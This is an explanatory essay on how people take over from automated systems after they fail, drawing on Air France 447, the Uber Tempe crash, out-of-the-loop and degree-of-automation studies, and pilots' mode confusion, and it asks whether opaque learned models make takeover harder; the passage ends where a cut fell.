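# Opaque AI systems and human takeover after failure

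## What taking over involves, and why opacity might make it harder

A takeover happens when a person resumes control from an automated system, usually because the system has failed or has met conditions it cannot handle. Pilots take over from autopilots, plant operators from process controllers, and drivers from automated driving systems. People often do it badly, and researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have been explaining why since at least the early 1980s. Engineers used to write the rules that automated systems followed. Many newer systems are models that learn their behaviour from data, and nobody can tell from a large model's parameters why it produced a given output. This opacity might plausibly make takeover harder, though the argument for that has several steps and could fail at any of them.

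### The steps of a takeover

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330, flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls". He raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer gave enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident agency's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) gives this history and adds that the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

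An A330's autopilot follows written rules, so no learned model was involved. But the accident's record is detailed enough to show the separate steps of a takeover. The operator (the person who supervises an automated system and has to step in when it fails) must notice the failure, understand the state it has left the system in, choose an action, carry it out, and then hold the system steady. All of this has to fit into the time budget, the time between the first sign of the failure and the moment when it is too late to act.

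The crew of flight 447 easily noticed that they had to take over, because the autopilot's disconnection was obvious. Eleven seconds later, the co-pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds". But the crew did not understand what the problem called for. The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and BEA found that the crew never connected what they saw with that procedure, so they did not take the action it prescribes. They also carried out the action they chose roughly, with fast sideways inputs that ran from one stop of the stick to the other. Even so, about 44 seconds after the disconnection they had nearly stabilised the aircraft, with the pitch reduced to about 6 degrees and the roll under control. Then the stall warning sounded, and the co-pilot who was flying responded with full thrust and more nose-up input.

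Pilots could handle the failure itself. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews had reported nine losses of reliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s, seven of them with a stall warning. In the incidents the airline later summarised, the nose stayed between 3 degrees below the horizon and 7 degrees above it.

Other systems fail while still in control. A well-designed one may issue a takeover request, a signal for the operator to take control, preferably with a few seconds to spare. In a silent failure, the system gives no warning, and the operator must notice the problem unaided. A test car that Uber had equipped with an automated driving system failed without a useful warning in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, killing a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by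 the US accident investigators at the NTSB, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The investigators' preliminary report, quoted by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, had found no faults or diagnostic messages and described the system as "not designed to alert the operator". Streetsblog (2019) reported from a later investigation document that an alarm did sound, but only 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for a driver to react. The system had calculated 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after first detecting the woman, that it could neither stop in time nor swerve. The operator spent most of those 4.4 seconds looking down towards her phone. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

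So in one takeover the operators failed to understand the problem, and in the other they failed to notice it. Human factors researchers usually discuss both failures under the heading of situation awareness, a concept largely due to the engineer Mica Endsley. It has three levels. First, the operator perceives what matters in the situation, as when the second co-pilot saw that the aircraft was climbing and said so. Second, the operator understands what those perceptions mean together, for instance that a raised nose and a rapid descent mean a stall. Flight 447's pilots never reached this level, according to the agency's chief investigator in The Independent's *'Faulty data misled pilot' in 2009 Atlantic Air France crash*. Third, the operator projects what will happen next, for example that an aircraft climbing steeply in thin air will soon run out of speed.

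People use a mental model, a working idea of what the system does, when and why, to understand what they perceive and project what will happen next. According to Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), the mental model directs attention to the information that matters and provides a way to combine that information into an account of the present and a forecast. If that is right, a poor mental model causes problems even before anything fails, because the operator will be looking in the wrong place.

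### Why the person kept for emergencies is poorly prepared for them

The best-known account of the difficulty is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns process plants. Bainbridge argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can specify, which leaves operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, including emergencies. As control systems become more advanced, more may depend on the remaining operator, while routine work does less to prepare that person.

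Taking over a process requires manual control skill. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output reaches its target smoothly, while inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target. The sense of when and how much to adjust fades without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. On taking over, such an operator may make the output swing, and then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own adjustments caused it. Takeover also tends to happen when something is wrong with the process, so it calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that an operator taking over needs to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

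Knowledge also fades without use. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. She reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Her next point, about knowing the present state of the plant, bears most directly on time budgets. Operators in manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up a set of predictions and half-made decisions. Someone who must take over at once has none of this and acts on minimal information. The captain of flight 447 is an example. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but when he came back into the cockpit about a minute and a half after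 the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet a minute and he had less than three minutes to work out why.

Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated system was close to impossible for a human operator. Staying attentive while nothing happens is difficult, and the monitor also has to know what correct behaviour looks like. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates this second point, saying that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for. When the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more variables and more precise criteria, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear how reliable the operator's judgement is.

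This last argument is about computers with fully specified rules. Even if the operator can inspect every line of such a program, they cannot follow it as fast as it runs. Bainbridge's design rule was that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when a better method exists. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the disagreement began. This rule anticipates much of the later debate about opacity. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

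Her paper contains no experiment. She cites studies for her claims about hand skill and attention, bases her remark about arriving early on the habits of control rooms, and supports her argument about monitoring by reasoning alone. The paper has still had a large influence. *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an editorial for its fortieth anniversary, gives 2,826 citations on Google Scholar. The details of flight 447 fit her paper well. Each of the three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed once on an A330 simulator in the fifteen months before the accident. The exercise simulated conditions shortly after take-off, with no alarms and with the flight controls in their normal state. BEA could not identify any other such training for them on an A330 or A340 simulator. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) notes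 that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

### Three things that "opaque" can mean

People call a system opaque for different reasons, and an argument about takeover can shift between them unnoticed. Model opacity means that nobody can tell from the system's parameters why it produced a given output. Display opacity means that the interface does not show the operator what the system is doing or why, whether or not its designers know. A system has unknown limits when nobody can predict the conditions in which it will fail. These problems often occur together, but a system can have one without the others.

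Suppose that engineers train a large neural network to set a valve from two gauges, each with a hundred marks. There are ten thousand possible pairs of readings. The engineers try every one, find forty in which the network sets the valve wrongly, and build a panel that shows both readings, the setting, and a warning light for those forty pairs. Nobody can say why the network does what it does, so there is model opacity. Its limits are known completely, and the operator sees everything that it takes in and puts out. (The panel cannot show the network's reasons, since nobody has them. To that extent model opacity always costs the display something.)

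Display opacity alone has long been a problem in process plants. An automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure, in Bainbridge's word, by compensating for it. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, the controller might open the inlet a little further whenever the level drops. The rule is simple, and everyone knows that the controller can do nothing more once the inlet is fully open. But if the panel shows only the level, the operator sees a steady reading until that point, and by then it may be too late to deal with the leak.

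The airspeed probe, a heated tube that measures air pressure, shows that a well-understood device can still have unknown limits. Any engineer can explain how it works, and a designer could put its raw pressure and the state of its heater on a screen, but none of that would have revealed in advance that ice crystals at high altitude could block it. Airbus told Air France in April 2009 that this kind of icing was a new phenomenon, which the makers had not considered when they developed the newer of two Thales probes. (Flight 447 carried the older one, and by then the limit was known from the airline's own incident reports.) The example applies to the probe at the design stage. The cockpit of flight 447 is a less clear case because its warnings were also misleading. The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall and the speed readings were invalid, and it came back when the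 co-pilot lowered the nose and the readings recovered.

These kinds of opacity have different remedies. A better panel fixes display opacity, and more testing reveals more of the system's unknown limits; neither requires anyone to read the model's parameters. The distinction also affects what we can conclude from an accident. The Tempe car belonged to the new generation of machines, but its crash involved design gaps that a reviewer could have found on paper, without interpreting the model. According to the investigation document that Streetsblog quoted, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and people had also decided that the system would leave emergency braking to the operator.

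### The argument, and what would count against it

With these terms the case for thinking that unreadable models make takeover harder can take a form precise enough to test:

1. To take over, an operator must notice the failure, understand the state that it has left, and act, all within the time budget.
2. Doing this depends on an accurate mental model of what the system does and where it fails.
3. Model opacity leaves operators with worse mental models than they would have of a comparable system with written rules.
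4. So model opacity makes takeover harder.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition for noticing and acting, but it is less certain that taking over requires understanding. Some failures have a standard response that works whatever the cause. In the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, for example, the pilot sets a known pitch and thrust without first finding out which speed reading to believe. An experimenter could give operators a response like this, let the system fail, and compare those who can say afterwards what went wrong with those who cannot. If both groups recover equally well, operators don't need to understand that class of failure to recover from it. The answer probably depends on the machine, because an operator needs to understand very little where stopping is safe. Bainbridge pointed out that a plant which is simple and cheap to shut down should shut itself down, while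 an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised.

To test premise 2, researchers would have to measure operators' mental models before anything fails, for example by asking them what the system will do in a series of situations and scoring the answers. The premise would gain support if the operators who predicted better also noticed failures sooner and recovered from them more often, and lose support if that advantage disappeared after accounting for where people were looking. It could disappear in cases like Tempe, where a driver who looked up in time to see a woman in the road would not need to know how the car classifies objects. Premise 2 also combines knowledge of a system's limits with knowledge of how it works. Someone who knows only that a car cannot cope with roadworks might do as well as someone who knows in detail how it steers. If only knowledge of limits helps, the problem with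 learned models would be that their limits are unknown, and engineers could reduce that problem by testing.

The argument depends most on premise 3, and especially on the word "comparable". A fair test would compare two systems that do the same task, fail equally often and have the same display, with operators who have practised equally long on each. If people predict the system with written rules better, that supports the premise. One objection is that operators don't read source code. They learn about a system from manuals, training and experience. Flight 447's pilots had practised this failure in only one kind of scenario, even though engineers could read the rules in the aircraft's computers. If operators predict both systems equally badly, having rules that experts can read does little to help the person at the controls.

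A defender of the premise can answer that opacity affects takeover indirectly. Engineers who cannot read a model will find it harder to describe its limits in a manual, design a display that shows the reasons for its outputs, or build a simulator exercise around its typical faults. This explanation is plausible and testable. If it is right, the gap between the two systems should shrink or disappear when the operators of the learned model get equally good documentation and displays. If the gap persisted, that would mean model opacity does some harm of its own.

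Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion could be true but matter little. If operators mostly fail at takeover whether or not the system is opaque, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, opacity can't make things much worse. A learned model that fails less often than its predecessor also gives its operators less practice, and they may handle the rare failure badly because of that. A comparison therefore has to hold the failure rate constant to separate the effects of opacity from those of lost practice. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that gives all operators the same failures, display and time, varies only the readability of the model, and measures how many operators recover control and how quickly.

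## Takeover problems that arise whatever the machine is made of

Operators were bad at taking over from machines long before they supervised learned models, which suggests a simpler explanation than opacity. Takeover may be hard because the operator has been watching the machine instead of doing the work. After hours of watching, an operator is poorly prepared to take over at a moment's notice, even if engineers can read every line of the machine's program. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. If it explains most failed takeovers, a readable model would help the operator very little.

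### What watching does to the operator

The psychologist Christopher Wickens has spent decades studying why people have trouble taking over when automation fails. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) traces the trouble to failures of noticing, failures of understanding and the loss of manual skill.

Noticing suffers because people look less at a process once a reliable machine is running it. Wickens predicts where operators will look from four quantities:

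chance of a glance = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly a display catches the eye, and effort is how much work it takes to look at it. Expectancy is how likely something is to happen there, and value is how important the task it serves is. If an autopilot has flown correctly on every run so far, the operator has little reason to expect an error on the next one, so expectancy falls and the operator checks it less often. Researchers call this complacency, though given these four factors it is a fairly sensible way to divide attention, and it works until the system fails. Conversely, *Ironies of artificial intelligence* notes that people often compensate for an unreliable system by watching it more closely when it is likely to have difficulties.

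The formula has no term for how the machine works inside. Opacity could still matter through expectancy, because an operator who doesn't know when a system tends to fail doesn't know when to look, though a list of the conditions in which it fails would solve this problem.

Even an operator who keeps watching may not understand what is going on. People remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are given, which psychologists call the generation effect. A navigator who chooses every turn has to take in the position, the traffic and the destination, while one who approves the machine's turns can look at the same map and retain much less of it. When the machine stops, the second navigator may have to work out the situation from scratch, even after looking straight at the display.

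The loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described takes far longer than an experiment of a few hours. Most participants in such experiments are also beginners, with no skill to lose. So laboratory studies of takeover mostly measure attention and understanding, and they probably understate the difficulty for someone who has monitored the same plant for ten years. (People who hand their work to AI agents may lose skill in a similar way.)

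Operators mostly can't tell when they have lost track of the situation, which makes it harder for them to make up for these problems. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. It also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, 45% reported that they had become more complacent, and 21% reported that they relied on it too much. Autopilot could both improve awareness and make drivers complacent, because a driver who is free to look around may see more at some moments and much less at others. But drivers who can't tell these moments apart don't know when to pay more attention.

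### More automation and worse recovery

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the passive processing explanation in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules people have written down. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control the participants kept. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss of awareness.

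A statistic called Kendall's tau shows how regular the pattern was. It takes every pair of conditions in an experiment and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau, corrected here for ties, is +1 if the outcome rose with every step up in automation and −1 if it fell with every step. In the 1995 experiment, tau was −0.84 between the amount of automation and performance after the failure, −0.84 between automation and situation awareness, and 0 between automation and workload. Participants with more automation had lost awareness even though they did not find the work any easier or harder, so fatigue or boredom from a lighter load is an unlikely explanation.

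Endsley's next experiment on the subject had different results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared various ways of dividing a dynamic control task between person and computer. The amount of automation had almost no relation to performance after a failure (tau = 0.025), and participants with more automation tended to have better situation awareness (tau = 0.60). Because the two experiments conflict, the earlier result can't yet be treated as a general rule.

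Part of the difficulty is defining "more automation". A machine can do more or less of the work at each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, it might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. Researchers say that one system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more at the same stage or also takes on later stages. This scale cannot rank some pairs of systems, such as a program that makes the whole diagnosis but leaves treatment to the doctor and one that gives a few hints about both.

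Wickens's hypothesis about the degree of automation is that the more work a machine does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails. He calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. He and Huiyang Li, Nadine Sarter and Angelia Sebok tested it in an experiment published in 2014, using a simulated robotic arm of the kind that astronauts operate. The operator has to combine three camera views to steer the arm past hazards to a target, which is hard. Participants either steered by hand, steered by hand with an orange line on the screen that showed the right path, or had an autopilot follow the line for them.

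According to Wickens, the automation was always correct during several hours of practice and the first six experimental runs. On the seventh run, the path coordinates were wrong. Participants steering by hand received the wrong coordinates. The orange line and the autopilot followed the same coordinates, and the autopilot moved the arm towards a table. The warning for nearby hazards also failed on that run, so the failure was silent.

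On the six good runs, each step up in automation had made the work faster and more accurate. On the seventh, participants with the autopilot did worst, measured by how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. Participants with only the orange line did only slightly worse than those who steered by hand.

This experiment is relevant to opacity because the autopilot was about as simple as an autopilot can be. It correctly followed a line that participants could see, but someone had given it the wrong coordinates. Even a perfect understanding of its program would not have helped a participant foresee the collision. Looking at the cameras would have helped, and Wickens attributes the worse result with the autopilot largely to how little participants monitored it.

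He had meanwhile joined Linda Onnasch, Dietrich Manzey and Huiyang Li to combine the results of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Their meta-analysis, also published in 2014, gives an average tau for each outcome:

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
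| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three averages differ significantly from zero, though the one for situation awareness only barely does. The average for workload narrowly misses significance, so it is at most a weak trend. The second row matters most for takeover, but it is less solid than the first. Of its nine experiments, five found worse performance with more automation, three found practically no relation, and one found the opposite. The method was also coarse. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, which meant a large difference in a small experiment could count as a tie.

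Onnasch and her colleagues drew attention to the boundary between automation that only helps people to assess the situation and automation that also helps to choose the action. In six of the experiments, the lower degree of automation was on one side of this boundary and the higher degree on the other. For these six the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. This fits the generation effect, because people who no longer choose actions lose the benefit of having worked them out. But only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote both. The boundary is a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weaker than the average makes it look.

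The link through situation awareness is weaker still. Wickens describes the loss of awareness in these data as a weak effect and adds that the correlation does not establish causation. The meta-analysis supports the claim that recovery tends to get worse as machines do more, but gives only modest support to any one explanation.

### Do experts have the same problem?

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study operators in realistic simulators, many of them in nuclear power. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 studies had used anyone other than students, and that one of those four had given military personnel a task outside their expertise. They objected that designers of nuclear plants and cockpits might rely on results from tasks that a student can learn in a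 few hours.

Only one of the four studies, which tested air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a failure, and its tau was 0. So in 2014 there was almost no direct evidence for or against the claim that more automation makes experts worse at takeover.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported an experiment of their own. Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of the work automated, using a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it will fall. The experimenters also looked for the predicted effects on workload and on performance after failures, and found neither.

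The rise in awareness was large. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier article describes what appears to be the same experiment, with four levels of automation, and reports a partial eta-squared of 0.30. This means that the level of automation accounted for 30% of the variation that remained after setting aside the other factors in the design. One possible reason for the rise is that a crew that no longer has to carry out each step of a procedure has more attention left for the plant. The same explanation may apply to Tesla drivers at their best moments.

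Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, published in the same journal in 2020. ("DOA" stands for "degree of automation".) They argued that the choice of simulation and measures, and the results themselves, limited what anyone could infer. The earlier article by Jamieson and Skraaning gives some support to the claim that there was no proper test. Its table has a column for how well people perform a task manually after the automation fails, but the nuclear experiment has no entry there. The lumberjack effect concerns people taking back a task that a machine had been doing, and a crew can deal with a failure in the plant without having to do that.

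Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each of the five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The meta-analysis shows that in fairly simple laboratory tasks, people with more automation tend to do worse when it breaks down. The nuclear experiment shows that more automation doesn't always reduce the situation awareness of trained crews, so designers can't assume it will. It is much weaker evidence that trained crews recover equally well whatever the degree of automation, because an experiment can fail to find an effect for many reasons, and small effects are hard to detect when few licensed crews are available to take part.

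Some evidence also suggests that experience does not protect people from a first failure. Wickens describes research with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They used an aid for resolving conflicts between aircraft, which worked perfectly until it recommended a manoeuvre that would have created a new conflict. Their success rate then dropped sharply, though the drop was much smaller when they had a display of the aircraft's altitudes. The research did not include a failure of a lower degree of automation, so it shows that takeover was hard for these people but not that more automation made it harder.

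The two sides disagree about the scale used to measure the degree of automation, as well as about the one experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report from a US aviation working group on airlines that had given their pilots a fixed ladder of automation levels, which several of the airlines then abandoned. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer in many combinations that do not form a ladder. If the degree of automation has no clear meaning in a cockpit, the prediction that recovery gets worse as it rises has no clear meaning there either.

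The researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Wickens includes broken hardware and software faults, but also automation that behaves in ways the operator's mental model did not lead them to expect. Under this broad definition, almost anything an operator has yet to learn about a system could become a failure of the system. A narrow definition would exclude an autopilot that does exactly what its designers intended, even if its pilots are baffled.

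Little of this dispute concerns the basic difficulty of taking over, which is what matters for the argument about opacity. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that a scale of automation can predict how well professionals will do, but they don't claim that professionals take over easily. The crew of flight 447 were professionals, and they struggled to take over.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is a more general version of the lumberjack effect. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she wrote that as a system becomes more automated, reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they need to. According to *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, more automation can mean that the machine performs more functions, works for longer, handles longer sequences of tasks, or does more of each task.

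The conundrum adds reliability to the lumberjack effect. This is awkward for designers, who are trying to make systems reliable, but it does not mean they should stop. Suppose one system fails once in a hundred runs and its operators recover nine times out of ten, so one run in a thousand ends badly. A better system fails once in a thousand runs, but its operators are so out of practice that they recover only four times out of ten. Takeover is far worse, but only 0.6 runs in a thousand end badly. The gain disappears if the better system's failures are also more serious, or if recovery gets worse faster than failures get rarer.

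*Ironies of artificial intelligence* argues that AI makes operators' loss of awareness worse in two ways. AI can handle more situations than older automation, so operators have even less to do, and its opacity makes it harder for them to judge how well they understand it. The first problem does not depend on opacity and would apply equally to a very capable system with written rules, if someone could build one. The two problems are easy to confuse because the most capable systems are now often opaque.

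Some writers have the same worry about algorithms that advise judges, caseworkers and border officials, and call it the control problem. They claim that people are bad at monitoring any algorithm that is highly reliable but not perfect, and that experts are about as susceptible as novices. They see no reason to think that machine learning will cause less complacency than older automation. They also don't think the problem depends on any special feature of machine learning, so their view is closer to the rival explanation than to the argument about opacity.

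Those who hold this view think training cannot rid people of complacency, so they look for ways around it. One is to use a tool that is plainly unreliable. A parole board that knows a risk score is often wrong will keep thinking about the prisoner. The score may still help, because it draws on more past cases than any member could remember. This works only while the tool stays mediocre. As it improves, the complacency returns, possibly without anyone noticing.

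Another way is to divide the decision. At a border, a machine might check passports while officers deal with customs and drugs. The person's part has to be demanding, and the machine has to do its part well enough that nobody needs to watch it. If the machine is only mostly reliable, the division can make things worse, because complacency seems to be most severe when people have other tasks to attend to. Where person and machine are about equally good at a task, they can also take turns, which keeps the person in practice.

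The remaining option is to keep the machine out of dangerous work until it makes far fewer errors than a proficient human. Automatic gearboxes passed that point long ago, and drivers don't monitor them.

The last two remedies require someone to know how reliable the machine is in the conditions it will meet, and in this respect a learned model might differ from a gearbox. A system can be right 99.9% of the time on average and still fail often in some rare condition that the tests left out. The owners would then remove the monitor, or give the monitor other work, because of an average that doesn't hold in that condition. As with the airspeed probe, the problem is that the system's limits are unknown.

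### What a study of opacity has to hold constant

Because of the out-of-the-loop problem, a simple comparison of old and new systems provides almost no evidence about the effects of opacity. A carmaker that replaces rule-based lane keeping with a neural network that does all the driving changes both the technology and the degree of automation. If drivers then become worse at taking over, either change could be the reason.

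So a fair experiment has to match more than the failure rate, the display and the operators' practice. Both systems would have to do the same work at the same stages and be right the same number of times before failing, because the length of that streak affects how closely people watch. The operators would also need the same other tasks. Each operator can experience a first failure only once and so could provide only one such measurement, which makes a large experiment expensive.

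Someone might do it with the robotic arm. Engineers could write one autopilot as a set of rules and train a neural network to steer the arm along exactly the same paths, including the wrong path on the seventh run. Participants would see the same movements with either autopilot. The only difference would be what the engineers could truthfully tell them beforehand about how each autopilot chooses its movements and where it is likely to go wrong. A third group, steering by hand, would show how much of the difficulty comes from having been out of the loop.

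The experimenters would also have to record where people looked, because opacity could affect takeover in two opposite ways. Participants who had heard that nobody understands the network might trust it less and watch it more, and so notice the failure sooner, but then take longer to work out what had gone wrong. If the experimenters measured only how many participants saved the arm, these effects could cancel out, and opacity would appear to make no difference.

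## Mode confusion and automation surprises in systems with written rules

Airline pilots work with automation whose designers wrote every rule it follows. Since the 1980s, many airliners have carried a flight management system, a computer that takes a route, altitudes and speeds from the pilots, then steers the aircraft and sets the engines to match. Readable rules were not enough to give many of these pilots a good mental model of the automation. According to the human factors researcher Earl Wiener, the questions pilots asked most often in these cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

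### Being in the wrong mode and being surprised

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given input. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner on which pilots use the same small window to enter either the angle or the rate of a descent. An angle of 2.5 degrees and a rate of 2,500 feet per minute look almost alike there, and the active mode determines which one the autopilot flies.

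Mode confusion means that the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another, and acts on that belief. To produce it deliberately, Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches in the mode that holds a flight path angle. On one approach an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent until the aircraft was well off its path. Until then they were confused about the mode but had not been surprised.

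In an automation surprise, by contrast, the system does something that the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. This can happen even to a pilot who knows which mode is active. One crew told Sarter and Woods that they had correctly engaged the vertical navigation mode, which flies a precomputed descent, but the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where the descent should have begun. Air traffic control had earlier held them at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The aircraft then descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

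Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, instead treat mode confusion as one kind of automation surprise, since both involve a gap between the machine's behaviour and the operator's mental model. Separating the two is still useful because they need different remedies. A clearer mode display might have helped Johnson and Pritchett's pilots, but the crew stuck at 29,000 feet could already read their mode and needed to know what it would do with an old altitude entry.

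### What experienced pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300 in three ways. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. The respondents had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours. About two-thirds agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots new to this sort of cockpit, 54% agreed with the second statement, compared with 11% of those who had flown a similar one before.

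Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common the problem was. The incidents the pilots described are more useful. In 38 reports, the problem was with how the system calculated and flew a vertical path. Another 28 concerned mode changes the pilot had not commanded. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system switches by itself to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb can change dramatically.

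Sarter also watched ten crews in 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft. They picked up the standard procedures fairly quickly, but in the later sessions their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot could describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal take-off and then fail to apply this to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, and it suggests that a good manual may not be enough to prepare operators.

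For the third study, 20 airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers set them tasks and asked questions. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and the other six were finishing their training. Just before take-off, each pilot had to say how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the thrust levers forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot must also disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out the disconnection. Three of those remembered it when the researchers asked about it directly, and two others said they would hold the levers back by hand, "just in case". One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

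Later, the pilots had to explain how they would leave the approach mode after it had locked on to the radio beams that guide a landing. Fourteen suggested at least one method that would not have worked. That could be dangerous if a controller had just told them to turn away from another aircraft. The researchers also cut off the beam that gives the correct angle of descent. The beam's symbols vanished from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a fault.

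The study measured pilots' mental models before anything went wrong and found large gaps, even among pilots who flew the aircraft for a living. Some were unaware of their gaps, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The results do not show how often pilots would fail in flight. Pilots were only asked about the aborted take-off, and a pilot who felt the levers move might have reacted correctly. The study also had no comparison group with simpler automation.

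Sarter and Woods blame both faulty mental models and displays that make it hard to follow what the automation is doing. Each makes the other worse, because pilots who cannot see why the system did something cannot learn from it, and those with a poor model don't know which part of the display to look at. Routine flying rarely exposes the problem, because pilots can get by on a few familiar modes and switch to simpler ones when they are busy.

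Newer designs did not eliminate mode confusion. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, ran full simulated flights of the Airbus A320, then one of the most advanced airliners, and found mode errors and surprises. They also saw more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an item in an aviation news digest, describes a survey by Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots reported an average of two mode confusions each per year. This count excludes confusions the pilots never noticed.

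Researchers still disagree about what kind of failure an automation surprise is. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts an account that judges the individual's thinking against a norm with one in which people and machines make sense of a situation together. Someone who holds the first view will probably want to train pilots to monitor better. Sarter and Woods are closer to the second, since they regard poor mode awareness as a symptom of bad coordination between people and machines. Their simulator results fit this view better, because 16 of 20 qualified or nearly qualified pilots left out the same step, which is hard to explain as a separate fault in each pilot.

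### How a pilot can cancel a level-off without knowing it

Everett Palmer of NASA recorded one automation surprise that is simple enough to follow rule by rule. It occurred in a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators. Rushby (2002) later analysed it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

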